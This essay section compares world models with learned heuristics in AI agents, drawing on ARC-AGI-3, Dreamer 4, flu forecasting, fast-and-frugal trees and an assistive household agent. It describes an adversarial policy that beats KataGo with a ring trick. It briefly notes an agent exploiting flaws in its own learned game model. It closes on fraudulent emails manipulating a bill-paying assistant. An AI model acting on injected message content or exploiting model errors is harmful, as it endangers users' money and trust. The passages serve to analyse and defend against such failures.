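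GPT-6 Astra does something similar unprompted. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning its moves. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

Astra's two scores differ because the standard set-up lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to carry forward, while the other also preserves its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the set-up that preserves reasoning, even with its reasoning effort set to "none". A system that is able to build a world model can therefore score low on a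 behavioural test because it lost track of what it had learned.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that Astra builds them but says nobody knows how robustly it does so. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and the same move always has the same effect. A system that models them well might still struggle with the open-ended problems that Gigerenzer's school calls uncertain, or with the opponents that concern Sterelny.

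### Are the predictions accurate and consistent?

A system with a good world model should be able to predict what an action will do. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested how well seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could simulate software environments. They predicted the resulting state correctly in 99–100% of cases where the action changed nothing, but in only 19–25% where it changed something. An overall score would hide this weakness, because a program that always predicted "no change" would get every case of the first kind right. These results date from May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra.

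Another test is whether a model's answers fit together. Suppose it puts the chance of a storm at 30%, the chance of a late delivery in a storm at 60%, and the chance of a late delivery without one at 10%. The overall chance of a late delivery should then be

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

If the model answers 40% when asked directly, its answers probably don't come from one consistent picture of the situation. *Latent Coherence* (2026) put questions of this kind to seven frontier models, and two of them each gave answers that agreed with one another to within about two percentage points on average. Within each model, answers with large discrepancies tended to be inaccurate. But consistent answers can also be wrong, since they could all follow from the same false assumption.

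Inconsistency is also weak evidence that a system has no world model, because people are inconsistent too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people fail in ways very similar to many of the failures that critics cite as proof that language models don't really reason.

### Agents that practise in a learned model

Some engineers train a world model deliberately instead of waiting for one to emerge. The best-known examples are the Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019. A Dreamer agent learns to predict what it will observe after each action, then practises on these predictions, so it can try many actions without taking them in the real environment.

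*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned the video game Minecraft in three stages:

1. It learned to predict how the game's images change in response to mouse and keyboard actions.
2. It learned to choose actions for particular tasks and to predict the rewards.
3. It improved those choices by trial and error inside its own predictions.

Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, which takes a long series of preparatory steps, without ever practising in the real game. According to the current version of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the agent's predictive model learned from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and was accurate enough for the agent to practise entirely in simulation. Practising this way is valuable where real mistakes are dangerous or expensive. The main drawback is that a more powerful model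 takes longer to generate each simulated experience.

Dreamer 4 uses its world model during training to form good habits, then acts on those habits without planning as it plays. Unlike the fixed routes of Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey, these habits respond to what the agent sees.

Other systems do use their predictions to choose actions. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports on WebDreamer, in which a language model describes what each possible click on a web page would do and then picks one. This worked substantially better than reacting directly to the page. But the survey also finds that errors build up when language models predict many steps ahead. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right and one error spoils the rest, a ten-step forecast is right about 90% of the time and a 100-step forecast only about 37%. Engineers therefore often keep predicted sequences short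 enough for the model to remain accurate, as *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) explains.

### Learned shortcuts are not fast-and-frugal heuristics

When researchers say that a network uses "heuristics", they usually mean shortcuts that it learned because they worked on its training data. A fast-and-frugal heuristic has explicit rules, so people can work out where it will succeed, but nobody wrote down the network's shortcuts, and people often don't know they exist until they fail.

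In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't become apparent until the second level, and Opus never recovered. This shortcut was a theory formed during play instead of during training, but it had the same weakness, because success on the first level didn't show where the theory would stop working.

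A network's shortcuts also needn't be frugal. A network may process every part of its input through billions of calculations and still rely on an accidental pattern. Gigerenzer and Brighton's evidence that simple rules can predict well comes from rules that use few cues and have low variance, so it isn't evidence that a network's shortcuts will predict well.

A language model can also use a heuristic in Gigerenzer's sense. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often solved block-stacking problems by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from scratch. This method ignores any stacks that are already partly right, so it can waste moves. But its procedure is clear and its range is known. It works for any arrangement of blocks if the table has enough room, and it never needs more than two moves per block.

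### Rivals or parts of one system?

"World model" and "bag of heuristics" can describe the same network, because the first refers to what a system can predict and the second to how it computes the prediction. For example, a network could predict the Othello board after a move by applying one general rule for flipping pieces, or by applying many narrow rules, such as "if Black has just played A4 and already holds C4, a white piece on B4 turns black". Vafa and colleagues cite later work suggesting that an Othello network used narrow rules of this kind. If the rules covered every possible position, they would together amount to a world model.

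The two descriptions conflict only where no narrow rule applies or two rules disagree. A network with a patchwork of narrow rules will fail in those cases, while one with a general rule should handle even rare positions. Finding narrow rules inside a network therefore doesn't show whether it has a world model. Researchers also have to test it in situations that were rare or absent in its training, as Vafa's group did with detours.

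Current systems also combine the two in other ways. Gemini used a stacking heuristic to construct a plan, and Dreamer 4 forms habits in an imagined world. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models have internal structures that can support something like understanding but, unlike human minds, use many different mechanisms in parallel. A model might therefore answer one question by recalling a fact, another by following a shortcut and a third by simulating what would happen, and its answers would not show which it had done.

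## When can heuristic decisions by artificial agents be trusted?

An AI system's answers don't show whether it simulated a situation or took a shortcut, so people who rely on it need another way to judge when a shortcut is safe. Gigerenzer advises looking at the environment. His stable-world principle holds that complex algorithms do best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, while simple rules can do better when the future may differ from the past in ways nobody can foresee. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), which Gigerenzer co-wrote, calls the same idea the unstable-world principle and supports it mainly with a comparison of flu forecasts.

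### Forecasting flu with one number

Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits related to flu. Google's engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries, fitted the model to data from 2003 to 2007, and tested it on the following year. Its estimates correlated at 0.97 with the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). But correlation is a poor measure of accuracy, because forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5% correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15%.

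The model then missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google increased the number of variables to about 160, and the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than half. After two more updates, Google shut the service down in 2015.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared its forecasts for every week from March 2007 to August 2015 with those of the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's figure will equal last week's official figure. The table gives average errors in percentage points of doctor visits.

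| Method | Error, using the CDC's final figures | Error, using the CDC's first-release figures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week's figure | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Regression on last week's figure | about the same | 0.24 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Repeat the figure from a year earlier | 0.73 | not given |

The CDC revises its figures after publishing them, so a forecaster at the time would have had only the first release. With those figures, the heuristic still beat Google's model easily, but a regression that re-estimated two parameters every week was slightly more accurate than either.

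Katsikopoulos and colleagues give three reasons for the result. Google's model had learned that flu comes in winter, so it failed when swine flu spread in summer. The heuristic uses only the latest figure, so old patterns can't distort its forecasts. And people search for flu symptoms out of curiosity when flu is in the news, which unintentionally corrupts the cue. Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, mention a related difficulty called the prophet dilemma, in which a forecast can change people's behaviour and so make itself wrong.

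### Is it simplicity or adaptability?

The economist Jennifer Castle agrees that forecasters should test complex models against simple rules. But in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, she doubts that simplicity explains the forecasts' accuracy and asks whether adaptability does instead.

The flu results suggest that adaptability matters more than simplicity. Repeating the figure from a year earlier is just as simple as repeating last week's, but its error was more than three times as large. The regression was a little more complex than the heuristic but adapted just as quickly, and it did as well or better. The heuristic also had the latest official figure, which Google's original model lacked.

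Suppose each week's reported figure contains a random error with a variance of 1. The table shows when recency helps by comparing the expected squared errors of a forecaster who repeats the last figure and one who averages the last ten.

| | Repeat the last figure | Average the last ten |
|---|---|---|
| The true level never changes | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| The true level takes a random step each week (variance 4) | 6.0 | 16.5 |

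Using only the latest figure nearly doubles the error if the level never changes, because the older figures are just as informative. If the level drifts, the older figures are out of date, and including them in an average makes the forecast much worse. Both methods are simple, so the difference in their accuracy comes entirely from how fast the level changes.

In their reply to the commentaries, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) describe the approach as "psychological AI", Simon's old idea of making computers smart by studying how people decide. They add a second rule, the trend-recency heuristic, which relies on the latest trend. If flu visits rose from 2.0% to 2.4%, expecting the same rise again would give a forecast of 2.8%. Because this rule is slightly more complex than the first and reacts to a different kind of change, it is again hard to credit simplicity alone.

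### How far does the principle extend?

Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite evidence from other fields. William Sherden found in 1998 that economists were better than simple rules at forecasting highly stable quantities such as government spending, worse at forecasting volatile ones such as interest rates, and about as good at forecasting economic growth, which lies in between. Shops and airlines use another recency rule to predict which past customers will buy again. Managers at an airline and a clothing firm said they counted customers as active if they had bought something in the last nine months. This rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing firm's, compared with 27% and 25% for a standard statistical model. The two methods tied for an online CD shop.

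Some of the evidence comes from fewer cases. The historian Allan Lichtman has used the same tallying rule to predict US presidential elections since 1984. It correctly picked Donald Trump in 2016, when polls favoured Hillary Clinton, but picked the loser in 2024. Because these elections happen only every four years, it takes decades to tell whether such a rule is reliable or has just been lucky.

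In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, AFP reported. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. These results count against a strong form of the principle, which implies that AI systems should struggle to forecast world events because they are so uncertain.

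Complex systems can therefore forecast well in an uncertain world, at least on questions like these. The results don't show that these systems beat simple rules, because the comparison was with people. A bot may also use a simple rule, for example by starting from how often similar events have happened. The principle is still useful, but only as practical advice to test a complex model against a simple, quickly adapting rule before relying on it.

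### Go has stable rules but not stable opponents

Katsikopoulos and colleagues list the board game Go among the successes of complex AI in well-defined settings. Go's rules never change, and the best programs have played far more games than any human could. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, also has a perfect world model of the game. It uses the exact rules to look ahead at positions that could follow each move, and a neural network to estimate who is winning in each position.

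In 2022, researchers trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker is weak by normal standards, but it leads KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo doesn't detect in time that the whole ring can be captured. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the attack can still work when KataGo searches ten million steps per move. One of the researchers learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

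Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions typical of the attack. For another, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. These two defences largely stopped the attackers KataGo had already met. The researchers then trained new attackers.

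| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, practised on known attacks | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, facing a different trick | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, practised on more attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

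KataGo needs only about 64 search steps to play at a superhuman level, so all these versions were far stronger than any person in ordinary play. More search and more practice made them harder to beat, but the attacker that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended version.

The third defence was to use a different type of neural network, a transformer, but the new program also lost to the ring attack. Several programs by other developers, including Leela Zero and FineArt, lost to it too, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

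In the "different trick" in the table, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids this. KataGo's search applies the rule correctly, and its network has an input that marks the forbidden moves. But the rule rarely matters in normal games, and the network seems to have learned to ignore it. The network is much like a heuristic that leaves out a cue because it is nearly always irrelevant, and this worked until an opponent set up a rare position where the cue mattered.

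A rich model therefore didn't make KataGo robust, because the program still needed a quick judgement of the positions where its search stopped. The researchers suspect the cause is self-play, since KataGo learned from games against copies of itself, which would hardly ever have tried such odd moves. Human beginners can learn to defend against the ring attack once someone explains it, but KataGo learned to stop only particular versions and kept losing to new ones. Tseng and colleagues conclude that even in a narrow game, a vastly superhuman program is hard to make safe against a determined opponent.

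People still regard the weakness as real. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a live broadcast that a human can beat the best programs by "playing dumb", making messy moves that the program follows until it collapses. He said a player could win this way even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). This was a claim, not a test. A month earlier the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had beaten KataGo two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin doesn't seem to have used the trick, so the match provides little evidence about whether it still works.

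### When planning magnifies a model's mistakes

KataGo at least has the correct rules of Go, but an agent that learns its own model of the world will get some of the rules wrong. Planning can make those errors worse, because a planner searches for the plans that score highest under the model, and some plans score highly because the model is wrong about them.

Suppose a delivery robot has a familiar route worth 12 points. It also uses a model to rate some unfamiliar routes. Each of these is actually worth 10, but the ratings have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The robot takes the route with the highest rating.

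| Unfamiliar routes considered | Chance that the robot takes one | Average real value of its choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 11.7 |
| 10 | 82% | 10.4 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 10.0 |

The more routes the robot considers, the worse it does. With 100 routes, the highest rating will average about 15, so the robot will also expect its mistaken choice to turn out well. A robot that always took the familiar route would get 12.

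An agent can run into the same problem while practising inside a learned model. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent in its own model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing, but these tricks didn't work in the real game. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the model more random, the tricks became unreliable there too, and the agent learned skills that carried over to the real game.

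The usual remedies limit how far the agent trusts its model. The robot could subtract 6 points from the rating of any route it has never tried. Even with 100 unfamiliar routes, it would then choose one of them over the familiar route less than 1% of the time. It would also reject most unfamiliar routes that were better, so the size of the penalty should depend on how bad a mistake would be.

### Fast-and-frugal trees

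Some designers use heuristics on purpose. A fast-and-frugal tree, like the heart-attack tree described at the start, is a decision tree in which every question can end the process. With ten yes-or-no questions, it has 11 possible endings. A full tree covering every combination of answers would have 1,024, and most hospitals would have few or no past patients for many of them.

The designer has to choose the questions and decide which answers end the process early. Suppose a tree checks for two warning signs, and 100 of every 1,000 patients are urgent. Each sign occurs in 80% of urgent patients and 20% of the others, independently within each group.

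| Tree | Urgent patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Treat as urgent at the first warning sign | 4 | 324 |
| Treat as non-urgent at the first missing sign | 36 | 36 |

The second tree makes fewer mistakes in total, 72 compared with 328. But the first is better if missing an urgent patient is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, which it easily could be. The two trees use the same cues in the same order, so someone who knew only which cues a hospital used couldn't tell whether its tree was safe.

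Katsikopoulos and colleagues mention a fast-and-frugal tree for predicting bank failures, which researchers built after consulting economists at the Bank of England. The tree did about as well as logistic regression at identifying which banks failed in the 2008 financial crisis. When accuracy is about equal, the tree can be the better choice because a regulator can explain it to a bank in a few sentences.

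An agent can also learn such trees itself. *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes an agent that has to cooperate with teammates it hasn't practised with. It uses a few observations to learn several small trees that predict what each teammate will do. If the predictions keep failing, it revises the trees or switches to others.

This lets the agent notice when a rule has stopped working. Suppose its predictions are normally right 80% of the time, and a teammate's change of habits lowers this to 40%. Three errors in a row would have a 0.8% chance of occurring before the change and a 21.6% chance after it, so they would be a good reason to revise the tree. The method suits teammates, who have no reason to hide a change. But a cheat could behave predictably a hundred times and then defect once when the stakes were high, and the agent would notice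 too late.

### An assistant that uses simple scores

Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, built a simulated household assistant that has to work out what people mean by commands such as "switch it on". It works in three stages:

1. The agent uses logical rules to discard impossible answers. A book, for example, can't be switched on.
2. The agent scores each remaining object on how well it fits the previous activity, how recently the user referred to it, and how well it matches the user's habits. It then adds up the three scores with weights.
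3. The agent picks the top object if it is at least 25% ahead of the next. Otherwise it asks the user.

In one example, a book has just been put on the table for the user, and the agent hears only "Could you switch on". The lamp scores highest at 0.42, compared with 0.24 for the television and 0.19 for the microwave, because lamps go with reading and this user often turns on a light after handling a book. The agent switches on the lamp without asking.

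The researchers tested the agent on 3,000 ambiguous commands and compared it with GPT-5.1, which received the same history of each user's behaviour.

| | Correct when it had to choose | Correct when it could ask and chose to answer | Share of commands on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic agent | 62.7% | 72.7% | 27% |
| GPT-5.1 with the same logical filter | 35.9% | 45.9% | 46% |
| GPT-5.1 alone | 30.9% | 41.1% | 46% |

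The heuristic agent was clearly better, but simplicity explains only part of its success. A version that scored objects by type, without a more detailed description of what they have in common, got 25.7% right, less than GPT-5.1. The full agent uses 2,508 concepts, such as "gives light and contains a bulb", to apply a user's habits to objects the user has rarely or never handled. It decides by adding up a few scores, which is closer to weighted tallying than to take-the-best, but those scores depend on a lot of knowledge.

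The test also favoured it in some ways. The researchers based the users' routines on descriptions by five people and gave each user consistent preferences. They set the weights using part of the data, while GPT-5.1 had to rely on its instructions. GPT-5.1 is also older than GPT-6 Astra, which did well at learning the rules of unfamiliar games.

The most useful result for judging trust is that the agent's accuracy fell from 26.4% with no history to 16.0% with the wrong person's history. A rule that closely fits one user can be worse than no rule for another, so an assistant in a shared home needs to check who is speaking before it applies what it has learned.

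### Does it help to keep the rule secret?

Fu and Sridharan can print out each score behind a decision, so a user who gets the television instead of the lamp can see why. Google never published the search terms behind Google Flu Trends, so outsiders could not check them. But people can game a rule more easily if they know it, as the loan experiment in Kenya showed. The recency heuristic would be especially easy to game, because raising last week's flu figure by one point would raise the forecast by a full point, compared with a tenth of a point if the forecast were a ten-week average.

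The Go attacks show that secrecy may give little protection. The attackers could only feed KataGo positions and see how it responded, without looking inside its network, yet they found a weakness that its developers hadn't known how to look for. Anyone who can use a system often enough can search it in the same way. A determined attacker may therefore find faults in a complicated system that its owners don't know about.

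A readable rule is easier to repair than a neural network. If applicants start faking one cue, the designer can remove it and predict how the rule's decisions will change. KataGo's developer could only add more training examples and hope that the network would generalize correctly from them. Publishing a rule makes most sense when nobody gains by faking its cues, or when the cues are hard to fake.

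### Questions to ask of a deployed rule

These cases suggest five questions for anyone who lets an artificial agent act on a heuristic. The table applies them to the heart-attack tree and to a hypothetical assistant that reads its owner's email and pays a bill if the message appears to come from a known supplier.

| Question | Heart-attack tree | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Is the environment stable? | Mostly, but the mix of patients can change | No, fraudsters keep changing their methods |
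| Can someone profit by faking the cues? | Hardly ever | Yes, and faking them is cheap |
| How much data supports the rule? | Past patients whose outcomes doctors know | Many old frauds, but none of the next kind |
| Can the agent detect that it has left its range? | No, but hospital staff often can | Often not, because a good fake looks ordinary |
| What does an error cost? | A missed patient may die, while a false alarm takes up a bed | One success may empty an account |

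The tree does well on the first three questions. A patient has little reason to fake low blood pressure and would find it hard. The tree's weakness is that it gives an answer for everyone. It classes a 45-year-old with normal blood pressure as low risk without anyone checking for an abnormally fast heartbeat. It would do the same for a patient whose chest pain came from something other than a heart attack. A hospital can reasonably use the tree if staff can overrule it, if someone compares its decisions with what later happens to patients, and if its exits reflect how much worse a missed patient is than a false alarm.

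The email assistant fails on nearly every question, and a more accurate filter may not make it trustworthy. Suppose a filter catches 99% of fraudulent messages. In triage, a 1% error rate means that one patient in a hundred gets the wrong treatment. But a fraudster can send 100 different versions of a message, and if the filter's chance of missing each one is independent, at least one will get through 63% of the time. A fraudster who learns from the failures will succeed more often. The filter's average accuracy therefore matters less here than how easily an attacker can exploit it, just as KataGo's strength against ordinary players didn't protect it from the ring attack.

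A different simple rule would work better. The assistant could treat emails only as information, never as permission, and pay nobody until the owner confirms the payment in a separate app. This rule is more frugal than the filter because it ignores how convincing a message is and relies on a single cue, whether the confirmation came through the app. A fraudster can't fake that cue by writing a better email. However, the owner is interrupted more often and may still approve a false invoice that the assistant has passed on.
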